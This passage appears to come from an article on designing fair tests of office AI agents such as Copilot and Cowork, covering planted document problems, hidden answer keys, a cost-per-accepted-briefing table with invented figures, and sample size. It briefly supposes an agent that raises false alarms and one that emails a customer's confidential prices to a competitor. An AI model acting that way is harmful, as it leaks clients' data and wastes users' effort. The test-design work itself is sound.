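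Testing both products with the same Claude model would show how much the rest of the software matters, while testing them on their default settings would show what most customers get. According to Millward, 90% of Copilot queries in the quarter to September used the Auto setting, so a test that used only the strongest model could make the product look better, or more expensive, than it normally is.

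The files should contain hidden problems that are common in offices. The testers could leave an old price list next to the new one, include two customers with similar names, or put different figures in the sales database and a spreadsheet. They could also protect the contract so Cowork can't read it. A good agent would use the right price, point out the conflicting figures and mention that it couldn't open the contract. Some tasks should have no planted problems, to show whether an agent raises false alarms.

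The reviewers would need an answer key, but the people using the agents shouldn't see it. Users should check the work as they normally would, while the testers record how long they take and which mistakes they miss. A user may accept a polished briefing with the wrong price in it, and a test based only on user approval would count that as a success.

The cost per accepted result then combines the agent's charges with the time people spend checking. Suppose two agents each write 100 briefings. Checking one takes 15 minutes, an employee's time costs $60 an hour, and writing a briefing by hand takes an hour. All the figures here are invented:

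| | Agent A | Agent B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Charges for 100 attempts | $500 | $770 |
| Checking all 100 | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| Briefings that pass | 80 | 90 |
| Cost per accepted briefing | $25.00 | $25.22 |
| Writing the rejected ones by hand | $1,200 | $600 |
| Average cost of all 100 finished briefings | $32.00 | $28.70 |

Agent A's charges are 35% lower than Agent B's, but the cost per accepted briefing is almost the same. Agent B is cheaper once the cost of writing the rejected briefings by hand is included. Both cost about half the $60 it takes to write a briefing without an agent. With either agent, checking the work costs more than the agent's charges, so an agent whose work is easier to check, for instance because each figure links to its source, could save more money than one with lower prices.

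The test also has to include enough tasks. If each agent attempts 100 different tasks, a gap between 80 and 90 successes is just large enough that luck is an unlikely explanation. One more failure in a 12-task test lowers the success rate by about eight percentage points.

An average success rate can also hide the most serious mistakes. If an agent prepares 99 good briefings and then emails one customer's confidential prices to a competitor, its success rate is 99%, but the company may regret using it. The testers should report serious mistakes separately, along with whether the approval step gave the user a realistic chance to stop them.
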